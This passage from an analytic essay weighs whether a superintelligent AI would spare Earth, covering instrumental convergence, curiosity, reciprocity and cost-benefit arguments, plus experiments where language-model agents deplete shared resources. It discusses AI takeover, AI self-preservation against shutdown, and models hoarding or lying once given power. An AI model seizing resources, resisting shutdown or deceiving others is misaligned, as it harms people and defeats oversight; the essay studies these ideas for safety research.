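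The reply seems correct, and it removes the reason to go dormant. It doesn't remove the reason to conserve, since the supply of order is still finite and the stars are still using it up. Under either view, a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would regard a shining star as waste. We would not be safe even if the hypothesis were true, because a civilisation saving fuel for a trillion years would want to collect it before going dormant.

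### A cool Earth and a diet of sunlight

James Lovelock, the chemist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth fit for life, offered a more local reason for machines to conserve. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon replace humans as the most intelligent things on the planet and would think thousands of times faster than we do. He was quite cheerful about this because he thought they would need a cool Earth just as we do. In his view, neither kind of life could last on a planet much hotter than about 50°C. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and plants and microbes help keep the surface cool, so he expected the machines to share our interest in keeping the living world going.

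This is a sensible argument for conservation, but it depends on the new machine civilisation having nowhere better to live than the Earth's surface and no better way to cool the planet. Under those conditions, killing the plankton would be foolish. But the Sun brightens by roughly 1 per cent every hundred million years, so a screen in space that blocked 1 per cent of its light would replace the plankton's cooling for a very long time.

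Lovelock's reasoning also sets an upper limit on the temperature but no lower one. Machines might prefer a much colder Earth than we do. Cooling its surface from 288 kelvin to 250 would reduce the minimum heat released by erasing a bit by 13 per cent and freeze most of the oceans. Machines might also prefer to be without liquid water and oxygen, which rust metal. Even if they kept living things to regulate the climate, they would need only the species that regulate it, and humans have recently been warming the planet.

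In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Morris (2025) starts from how humans and machines get energy. Humans are heterotrophs, which must consume other living things, while autotrophs such as plants make their own food from sunlight or chemicals. Morris thinks heterotrophy has given us a habit of zero-sum competition, which we are needlessly building into AI. He argues that an AI without this bias that could improve itself would probably come to see that such competition works badly in the long run. It would seek a stable, negotiated balance with other intelligences as a result of its self-improvement, without anyone having to impose human values on it. Morris acknowledges that the framework is speculative.

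Like Bostrom, Morris expects advanced AI to protect its own continued operation. Morris goes further and treats this self-protection as part of being intelligent, and so recommends reciprocal incentives instead of trying to contain and control AI.

A mind that lived on sunlight would not need to eat us, which removes one motive for harming us. An adult human body contains roughly 600 megajoules of food energy, and a hectare of land receives that much sunlight in five minutes, at an average of about 2 megawatts. The mind would therefore have no good reason to farm people for fuel, but it might well want the land. Plants compete fiercely for light even though they don't eat one another. Trees grow tall largely because taller neighbours would shade them, and very little grows on the floor of a dense spruce plantation. A mind that lived on sunlight would similarly have a serious conflict with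 us over our fields. Negotiation might settle that conflict if we had something the mind wanted, but its living on sunlight doesn't mean that we would.

### How much do all agents share?

So far, this section has assumed that almost any agent would want more resources. Some philosophers doubt this. If they are right, living planets would seem safer, since an agent with no interest in resources would have no reason to take ours.

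Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He models this by choosing her desires at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. He finds that in a one-off decision between any two acts, she is just as likely to rationally prefer the first as the second, even if the first would gain her a galaxy. She might want only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay that.

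Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. Anyone who says a superintelligence could get resources too easily for the drawbacks to matter is already guessing at its desires, because a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want.

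He does find some biases. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions she is also more likely than not to preserve her present desires, and she favours choices that may give her further choices later. This last bias looks like a general argument for conservation. Suppose somebody offers her a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one. Only one of her five possible plans takes the first prize, so if every plan is equally likely, there is an 80 per cent chance that she waits. Leaving a forest standing is similar to waiting, since she can still fell it later.

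But a bias towards further choices can lead a planner to take risks. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same choice again. If other things are equal, she is more likely to play, because so many of her plans begin with playing. For the same reason, a randomly chosen mind might prefer repeatedly gambling with a planet to preserving it.

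His results also show that in a realistic decision among *n* acts, where Sia may care about the act itself as well as what it leads to, the chance that she chooses any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose her only options were to fell all of a forest, half of it or none of it. If her desires were random, she would have at least a 25 per cent chance of felling everything and at least a 25 per cent chance of felling nothing. This gives little reason to predict that she would seize the whole forest, and it does not show convergence on restraint.

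One objection is that comparing plans two at a time misses what they have in common. Suppose Sia has a thousand plans, each equally likely to be chosen, and 990 of them begin with building a power station. She will very probably build a power station. In an online discussion of an early draft, Gallow agreed that having more plans that begin with an act counts in favour of that act. But he added that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given case.

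Another difficulty is that arguments like Bostrom's depend on some account of what it means to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two kinds of account, one based on probability and the other on fit, and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. Anyone who claims that sparing a forest promotes almost every goal also needs such an account.

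Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people tend to confuse: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. People who fear an AI takeover need the third claim, and he thinks their usual arguments don't establish it.

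The prudence argument has the same gap between its premises and its conclusion. Conserving resources would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents would do it, or that they would go as far as leaving a whole living planet alone. An agent might decide that keeping a seed bank was enough. These doubts therefore don't support the convergence claim, because anyone who uses them to dismiss predictions of seizure must also give up predictions of conservation.

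Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that formalises the idea of keeping options open. Roughly, if one act leads to at least as many possible futures as another, it is at least as likely to be best under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among outcomes. Shutdown leads to a single state that never changes, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. The same argument could apply to extinction. If felling the forest leads only to bare ground for ever, most shufflings favour leaving it standing, at least for now.

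But the result depends on how we count the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours going there. It seems absurd that an agent would give up the world for Dreamland, and if it wouldn't, the number of states isn't what matters. Likewise, if we count ten thousand slightly different factories that could be built on the bare ground as separate states, the theorem no longer favours the forest.

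Thorstad adds that shuffling an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent itself. He could do many terrible things to an old lady who wants to cross the road and only a few kind ones, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that he would help her. We need to know how an agent acquired its goals. He concludes that predictions about power-seeking require substantive assumptions about how a system works and how it was trained. Predictions about conservation surely require them too.

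Even the claim that an agent would preserve its own goals is in dispute, although Gallow regards it as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to do so. This matters for conservation because a planner saves for its own later purposes. If there is a 1 per cent chance each century that it will stop wanting timber and start wanting something its present self doesn't care about, it has a reason to discount later timber by an extra 0.01 per cent a year. That would hardly change how it manages a fishery, but it would be enough to make it clear a forest that takes ten thousand years to grow back. A civilisation with goals that changeable should not save energy for a trillion years.

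A planner that conserves a resource may stop when conditions change. The timber planner with a discount rate of 2 per cent keeps 300 tonnes of forest standing, but it would fell all of it as soon as it could earn 6 per cent on another investment. Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental reasons to keep a superintelligence safe, because it would turn on people as soon as it expected to achieve its own goals better without them.

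## Why an indifferent mind might spare others

A planner who keeps a forest only as an investment has reason to clear it when something else pays better. Beings that a mind has no use for might be safer. Even without much benevolence, the mind might leave them alone because it finds them interesting, because something stronger may learn how it treated them, or because sparing them takes so few resources that slight concern is enough.

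### Zoos and curious machines

In 1973 the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that advanced civilisations might be common and might have set the Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. His zoo hypothesis predicts that we will not find them, because the animals in a perfect zoo would never notice the keepers. It also requires every civilisation that can reach us to leave us alone, since a single trespasser could reveal the secret. One civilisation powerful enough to police the others could enforce this, but our safety would then depend on its motives, which the hypothesis leaves open. If such civilisations exist, they have also done little to protect us from harm, since they let smallpox kill some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone.

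Musk proposes curiosity as a motive. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the remark in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk still held this view in July 2026, when he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that he thought a curious and truth-seeking AI would "foster humanity". When his interviewer reminded him of an old prediction that people would at best become the machines' pet Labradors, he answered that Labradors are pretty happy.

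His most recent account comes from a podcast with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which aired on 20 October 2026. According to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk said that a curious AI would naturally see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. He doubted that people could give orders to a mind a million times more capable than they are. He expected it to treat us roughly as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by drawing a boundary and leaving them to live their lives. This is very close to Ball's zoo. Musk was not certain of it, and Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* quotes him joking, "I hope AI is nice to us."

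He set out the reasoning more fully in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a mind that wants to understand the universe will want to know what becomes of humanity. If it eliminated us, it could make very few extra robots, much like the ones it already had, and would lose everything it could have learned by watching us. This is a better argument than simply calling humans interesting because it compares what the same small amount of matter would add to the mind's knowledge as humans or as robots, and a mind with a billion identical robots would learn almost nothing from one more.

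Before Musk made this argument, Patel had asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk had answered that we are "more interesting than rocks". That is true, but rocks are not the only alternative. Patel suggested that an AI could turn us into something more interesting, and later added that it could make a million varieties of robot, though he allowed that it might also keep people on Earth. He also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists sought the truth in physics without making their governments any safer, and that humans study the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have at least protected some chimpanzees, and that he would tell Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. But an AI that followed this instruction would have a goal about humans as well as its curiosity, and that goal, rather than the curiosity,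 might be what protected us.

### What curiosity does to its subjects

Alexander replies that many scientists find fruit flies fascinating, and the flies are worse off for it. A curious mind might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also run out of questions. Scientists have sometimes kept colonies of contented rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Alexander expects the mind to scan everyone, destroy the originals, and run mostly crude simulations until it loses interest in those too.

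He also asks what the mind would be curious about. If it measured interest by complexity, it might prefer random noise to people, since noise is harder to compress. If it wanted to be certain about every atom in the solar system, it could empty the solar system. Some of these examples are partly jokes, but Astral Codex Ten is right that curiosity gives a mind a reason to find things out, while how it treats the things it studies depends on its other goals.

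A defender of Musk could reply that some things can't be learned from a recording. Suppose the mind wants to know what these particular people will do over the next thousand years, and the only way to predict this is to track every relevant detail of every brain and river. An exact simulation might use more energy than the planet does, so letting the planet run would be the experiment that uses the least energy. Van Belle adds that machines without biological bodies might be unable to reproduce some human experiences. He calls this a reason for insurance, which is much the same as option value.

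These are decent reasons to keep the original for a while, but they apply only if the mind wants our exact history. If it wanted general lessons about intelligent species, crude simulations might be enough, just as someone studying turbulence doesn't need to track every drop in a particular river. Van Belle also warns that being valued can be harmful, since people kill rhinoceroses for their horns and sharks for their fins.

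Musk's view of simulations is awkward for his argument. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*, he told Isaacson that if we are living in a simulation, "any simulations that are boring will be truncated". Whoever ran those simulations would have much the same curiosity as the AI he hopes to build, yet would switch off any subjects that stopped being interesting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, test this kind of reasoning on a goal that sounds less noble than curiosity. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. They argue that it would not need to keep us for our symmetry or the many wheels we make, because it could arrange our atoms more symmetrically and make wheels in a factory without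 us. Even if it specifically valued human symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares use egg farming as a real example. People still have no better way to make eggs than to keep hens, so hens are about as safe as being useful can make them. Yet farmers have kept them in miserable conditions and bred them to lay faster. Some farms treat hens better because some people care about them, which the desire for eggs alone would never have achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind would keep people alive, healthy and free only if it cared about them at least a little.

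There may have been a million wild chimpanzees in 1900, and there are probably fewer than 300,000 now, mostly because people wanted their forests for timber, farms and mines. Human curiosity about chimpanzees led to some careful fieldwork, but it also led scientists to infect some with hepatitis and launch others into space. Chimpanzee reserves exist largely because some people care about the animals. If an AI treated us the same way, our species would survive in a small part of its former range.

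### Treating the weak as you hope the strong will treat you

A mind that doesn't care about us might still worry about how something stronger will treat it. Van Belle uses "recurprocity" for the idea that a mind can hope a superior species will treat it roughly as it treats its own inferiors. An AI could expect to meet a superior quite soon, because a better AI would probably replace it.

Recurprocity is one of eight principles he thinks a superintelligence might hold. He gives each a confidence level, which he calls subjective and tentative, and says no empirical evidence supports the list.

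| Principle | What it says | Van Belle's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recurprocity | Treat the weak as you hope the strong will treat you | High |
| Insurance | Keep other species in case their qualities prove irreplaceable | High |
| Precaution | Protect beings that may be sentient | High |
| Finer distinctions | Judge individuals separately from their group | High |
| Greater variety | Superior minds differ morally more than humans do | High |
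| Gradualism | Give less sentient species fewer rights and resources | High |
| Rising morality | More sentient beings have stronger moral qualities | Low |
| Family loyalty | Favour parents and offspring | Low |

The list supports the convergence claim less than it seems to. Rising morality would help the claim most, but Van Belle has little confidence in that principle, partly because power corrupts. He is much more confident that superior minds would vary, and says the worst might be more malicious than we can imagine. Gradualism also allows a mind to put its own needs before ours by an unspecified amount.

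In "Message to Any Future AI" (2018), the Russian writer Alexey Turchin tries to put the argument from reciprocity directly to any AI that reads the internet, whoever builds it and whatever its goals. He argues that the AI would be wise to make the small sacrifice of keeping humans alive, because it can't rule out that it is in a simulation testing its behaviour, or that it will one day meet a stronger alien AI that cares how it treated its makers. Musk also thinks that what people publish may influence later AI systems, and told Isaacson that we should put fewer dystopian AI scenes online.

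The argument works only if somebody observes the act. A successor AI might inherit the records, but the first AI may have built that successor and designed it to be loyal. Aliens might arrive millions of years later and find only what the AI chose to leave. They might still learn something by examining the AI, if they were good enough at reading minds. People running a simulation could see everything, so they would be the most reliable observers, but we have the least reason to think they exist.

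The observer also needs a reason to reward the AI for sparing us. By the time aliens meet the AI, it has already spared us or destroyed us, and a reward won't change that. They might reward it to impress a stronger mind, but that mind would need a similar reason to reward them. The strongest mind has nobody to impress, so if every mind knew its rank, the second strongest would expect no reward from the strongest, the third would expect none from the second, and so on down to the AI deciding whether to spare us. In practice, no mind could be sure that it was the strongest in the universe, so some of the incentive might survive.

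An indifferent AI might also spare humans to show aliens how it treats the helpless. Keeping promises to a neighbour who can retaliate would show less, because even a selfish agent has reason to do that. An AI that had treated helpless humans well would be a safer ally for aliens who thought they might one day be the weaker party. Aliens who expected to stay stronger would care mainly about whether the AI kept its bargains with them.

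Finally, the stronger minds' norms would have to favour preservation. Bostrom doesn't assume that his cosmic host's norms would put humans first. He suggests that focusing only on the welfare of people and other Earthly creatures may be objectionable and unwise.

Powerful parties have often made rules about weaker ones without protecting them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on how to claim African territory without fighting one another, and no African state took part. A cosmic agreement might similarly assign each living planet to the nearest advanced mind. If the strongest minds were total utilitarians, they might punish an AI for leaving a planet to us when it could support more well-being. If they prioritized preventing suffering, they might punish it for leaving wild animals to suffer.

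### Half a billionth of the sunlight

A mind with enough resources might be able to spare us while giving up very little. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres and is a distance *D* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it catches a fraction π*r*²/4π*D*² of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A mind that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and still keep more than 99.9999999 per cent of the energy. The Earth-Cosmos Binary relies on similar arithmetic. Some effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, conclude that superintelligences will leave us alone because the solar system is so big.

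Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Even if he gave money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that. Arnault could give you the money, but Yudkowsky's point is that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

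People might hope to trade for the sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia can make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns in 26 hours, and Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps some for buns, Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five. But the example assumes that both countries go on existing. If Freedonia could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land, rather than one by trading, trade would not protect the Sylvanians. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many owners that work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

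A superintelligence might also want little and stop after taking a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that an AI company would consider such a machine a failure and build another. Even a lazy mind might build an energetic one to serve it because that took the least effort. He thinks it very unlikely that every member of a diverse set of superintelligences would be easygoing, and just one that wasn't could take all the sunlight.

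### A trillionth part of kindness

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about superintelligences that don't care about us. One reader of the LessWrong version of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, agreed that it holds for them. It is harder to say whether a superintelligence would have no concern for us at all.

Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about this on LessWrong in 2023. Christiano thought that people care slightly about whether weak creatures get what they want. We kill cows when it helps us, but we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit, and he thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak beings happened to exist. An AI might care far less than that and still give us a trillionth of its resources, which could be plenty. He claimed only that nobody should be confident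 that an AI wouldn't do this. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 per cent.

Soares doubted that human kindness works this way. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them become creatures that understood friendship. A mind with a trace of concern for us might likewise use a trillionth of its resources to improve us by its own standards, or to make new creatures that were easier to please. We would be safe only if it cared about existing people and what they themselves want.

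Soares is right that there are many similar kinds of concern for others, and that most would not lead a mind to leave us alone. But Christiano's argument requires only a reasonable chance that the right kind is present, and an AI trained on human writing has at least encountered the idea that people should decide how to live their own lives. Aliens might not have that idea. It would probably depend on how they had lived with one another and with their animals.

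Even the right kind of concern for people might not protect the rest of the planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. The Earth receives about 200,000 times that much power from sunlight. A mind that cared only about people could feed them in a sealed habitat and use the oceans and forests for something else.

### The rest of the bill

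Sparing the Earth could limit an AI's early growth as well as deprive it of a little sunlight. An AI that began here would have its first factories here. If its energy use started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, its waste heat would be enough to warm the planet by 12°C after about ten years. To spare the Earth, it would then have to slow down or move its industry into space, while an AI that didn't mind boiling the oceans could keep growing here.

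Leaving a gap in the collectors wouldn't be enough to spare the Earth either. Suppose they orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does, catch all the light except the sliver aimed at us, and eventually give off the energy as heat in every direction. About as much infrared radiation would reach the Earth as sunlight does now, and the planet would absorb nearly all of it on top of its usual sunlight. By the same rough method as the 12-degree estimate, the Earth would warm by about 70°C. To prevent this, the mind would have to aim its waste heat elsewhere or shade us from it, which would take a small amount of its resources.

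An indifferent mind might also want the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light years, and that a mind needs matter to make computers. A mind that dismantled the Sun could still light the Earth with lamps. Matching the Earth's present sunlight for a billion years would take about 5.5 × 10³³ joules, or some 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the energy in the Sun's mass, though somewhat more in practice because no lamp is perfectly efficient. If the mind had to leave the Sun as it was, sparing the Earth would mean giving up nearly all the matter in the solar system.

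The last drawback of sparing people is that, having built one superintelligence, they might build another, which could compete with the first for the same galaxy. Forests can't build a rival, so they are safer to keep than people, even though they use more sunlight.

### One inequality

These reasons and costs fit into one rough inequality. A mind spares the Earth if

*I* + *pg* + *k* > *s* + *h* + *d* + *v*

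where every term except *p* is a share of all that the mind could ever achieve:

- *I* is what it would learn from the living Earth beyond what it could learn from a recording or from another use of the planet.
- *p* is the chance that a stronger mind rewards it for sparing us, minus the chance that one punishes it for this, and *g* is how much it would gain or lose.
- *k* is the value it places on leaving us alone for our own sake.
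- *s*, *h*, *d* and *v* are the costs of lost sunlight, of keeping heat away from us, of delay and of possible rivals.

Suppose that the mind can eventually use a billion stars like the Sun for a billion years.

| Cost | Assumption | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, *s* | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of one star in a billion | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Heat, *h* | A thousand times the cost of the sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
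| Delay, *d* | One year in a billion | 10⁻⁹ |
| Rivals, *v* | A one-in-a-million chance of losing a tenth of everything | 10⁻⁷ |

The mind would lose only as much by giving up the sunlight for a billion years as by starting about a seventieth of a second late. The losses from delay and rivals are far larger because they affect everything the mind will ever do, not just its use of one planet. A year's delay would matter even more to a mind that cared mainly about the next thousand years.

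If *k* is a trillionth, or 10⁻¹², it outweighs the loss of the sunlight and the heat about 2,000 times over. That would be enough for an alien civilisation to spare us if it already had its billion stars, feared nothing from us and was in no hurry. But it would justify only about nine hours of delay, so it wouldn't restrain a new AI on Earth that faced all the losses in the table. Restraining that AI would take a *k* of about one ten-millionth.

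The AI could reduce the risk and delay of sparing us by moving its factories to Mercury, confiscating our computers and watching us closely. If these measures cut the danger from rivals to almost nothing and delayed it by only a few hours, a trillionth might be enough after all. But people would then live in a reserve where they could not invent anything important. This would not be the kind of preservation the convergence claim needs, because people and their cultures would not be free to change.

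If the stake *g* is half of everything, *p* has to be only a little over one in five million for reciprocity to cover all the costs in the table. But *p* is the chance of a reward for sparing us minus the chance of a punishment for it, and nobody knows how to estimate either. If the chance of a reward is one in a million and the chance of a punishment is 0.9 in a million, then *p* is one in ten million, *pg* is 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the mind destroys us. If punishment is more likely than reward, reciprocity becomes another reason to destroy us.

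Curiosity would also be enough if the mind still had a great deal to learn from the Earth. Suppose living people and forests would provide a millionth of everything a purely curious mind could ever learn. That would be about ten times the losses from sparing the planet shown in the table. But if a recording preserved 99 per cent of that knowledge, *I* would fall to 10⁻⁸, which is less than those losses, so the mind would make the recording and take the planet.

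If *I*, *p* and *k* are all exactly zero, a mind has no reason to accept even the smallest loss to spare the Earth, so Yudkowsky is right about truly indifferent minds. If *k* is tiny rather than zero, the result depends largely on timing. Delay and rivals matter most while a mind is new and still depends on the Earth. Once it is established among the stars, the only losses left are those from the sunlight and the heat, and a *k* of one part in 10¹⁵ would be enough to outweigh both.

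## Do more capable minds show more care?

Once an advanced mind no longer needed the Earth or feared its people, even slight concern for them would be enough to save the planet. People who expect advanced minds to be wise usually expect much more concern than that, because they think concern grows with ability. There is some evidence on whether it does, from comparisons between people of different ability, societies with different levels of wealth and technology, and successive generations of increasingly capable language models.

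A "wise" mind can mean one that has the power to act, knows what others need, is concerned for them, or uses its power with restraint. Any of these traits can grow without the others. A child who finds an injured bird may care about it a great deal and still kill it by feeding it bread and milk. A confidence trickster may understand how lonely a widow is and use that knowledge to empty her bank account. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* likewise argues that an AI good at working out people's intentions and feelings could look after them better, but could also deceive them better and escape their oversight.

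Restraint doesn't require concern either. Two countries with nuclear weapons may leave each other alone for decades out of fear, and the timber planner keeps 300 tonnes of forest standing because it wants the yearly harvest. A mind that cared deeply about wild animals might still lack restraint and destroy the forest they lived in.

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) argues that intelligence and wisdom are separate. He opposes what he calls the "intelligence-completeness thesis", which holds that a sufficiently intelligent system will look further ahead, consider more of those it affects and avoid irreversible losses, because doing so helps it achieve whatever goal it has. Chang concedes that smarter systems do handle such things better on average. But a mind that considers others only because this helps with its own goals has knowledge and restraint without concern. Most experiments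 measure restraint, such as fish left in a lake or money left in a pot, so what they show about care depends on why the subjects held back.

### Clever groups and rich countries

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos studied how intelligence affects cooperation. They gave volunteers a reasoning test and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Pairs within each group then played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12.

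After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a player could expect three more on average. A player who cheated gained 2 units at once, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, the player lost 23 units in each later round, or about 69 in all. Both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation, but cooperation rose in the higher-scoring groups until nearly everyone cooperated, and declined in the lower-scoring groups.

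This is good evidence that intelligence can help people cooperate, but it doesn't show that the cleverer players were kinder. If they had been, they should have cooperated more from the start. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, the difference between the groups disappeared. They also sorted volunteers by agreeableness, the personality trait probably closest to concern for others, and found that it raised cooperation only for a while. The cleverer players seem to have been better at learning that cooperation benefited them.

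Rich societies offer another test. In 1995 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that many kinds of air and water pollution rise as a poor country grows and then fall as it becomes rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Most of the pollutants they studied began to fall before income reached $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars. If every kind of environmental harm followed this curve, any society would eventually become clean as it grew richer.

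The link between rising income and falling pollution is strongest for harms that fall on the people who can stop them. Voters who breathe sulphur dioxide can demand cleaner power stations and enjoy the results within a few years. Carbon dioxide does harm across the whole world and over centuries, and emissions kept rising in most countries long after incomes passed $8,000. Some rich countries have since cut their emissions substantially, so wealth doesn't prevent restraint. But a country can clean its own air by importing goods from dirtier factories abroad. We can't infer much from this about how a rich civilisation would treat a planet with no voters.

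Concern for nature and animals has grown over the past half-century. By 2024, governments had protected about 17.6 per cent of the world's land and 8.4 per cent of its oceans, and the European Union had banned bare battery cages for hens. But the conservation charity WWF reported in 2024 that the wild vertebrate populations it tracks had shrunk by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020. That figure averages the changes in thousands of populations, so it doesn't mean that 73 per cent of wild animals have gone. People also now kill more than ten times as many chickens each year as they did in the early 1960s.

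These figures are compatible with a real increase in concern, because power grew too. If a society becomes able to clear ten times as much forest, and concern leads it to clear half as large a share of what it could, it will still clear five times as much as before. Advanced minds would have far more power than we do, so their concern would have to be far greater than ours just to keep the damage constant.

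### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether language models in a simulated society would exhaust a shared resource. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the five agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners sharing a river.

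Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in simulations lasting up to 12 months. GPT-4o did best, reaching the end in 53 per cent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent, and most of the others never did. Models that were better at answering questions about the resource also preserved it for longer. Accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in average survival time.

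More capable models were therefore more sustainable, as the convergence claim predicts. But as Piatti and colleagues point out, even a purely selfish agent has to limit its catch if it wants fish in the future. The weaker models mostly lacked an understanding of where their choices would lead. A moral prompt based on the question "What if everybody does that?" seemed to help them, lengthening survival by about four months on average. However, the prompt also included the exact catch above which stocks would fall, so the agents didn't have to work that out themselves.

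In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery test with three runs for each model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. They then replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates had to clear away. Although the arithmetic was equivalent, nearly all the models now lasted the full 12 months, including several that had emptied the lake almost at once. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they had not done in the fishery test. Curvo and colleagues suggest that this reflects the way people share household chores. If so, some of the models' apparent restraint is learned from human writing about chores.

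The convergence argument also requires a mind to remain restrained once it becomes too powerful for others to resist. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested something similar on a small scale. Four agents shared a pool of $120, and whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original amount. In one version, all four were equals and could take up to $30 each. In another, a "boss" had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, a "king" also chose last but could take everything that remained. In a fourth, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

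| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Five runs is a small number, but the pattern is clear. GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, and it managed the pool perfectly until one agent could take everything. GPT-4o-mini could work out sustainable amounts, answering every question correctly in a separate test, but its groups still collapsed almost immediately once they had a king. Kings had a similar effect on people in the laboratory experiment that Borah adapted.

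Even the kings who held back may have done so out of self-interest. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Suppose the three subjects take $30 between them in every round, leaving $90. A king who takes all of it earns $30 and ends the game. A king who takes $30 earns $25, and the remaining $60 grows back to $120. A king who takes $30 in each of the first 11 rounds and all $90 in the twelfth earns $305.

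So a completely selfish king who planned ahead would look considerate until the last round. In the long-lasting runs that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little at first and a large share at the end. A long-lived pool, like the timber planner's standing trees, is therefore poor evidence of care.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote laws for their fishery as short computer programs and voted on them. When the lake could feed all five, 75 per cent of communities with lawmaking lasted without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of those without it, though after correction for multiple comparisons this difference could be chance. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, the shares were 2.5 per cent with lawmaking and zero without. The agents often proposed expelling somebody, but they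 nearly always voted against it when the ballot showed who it would be.

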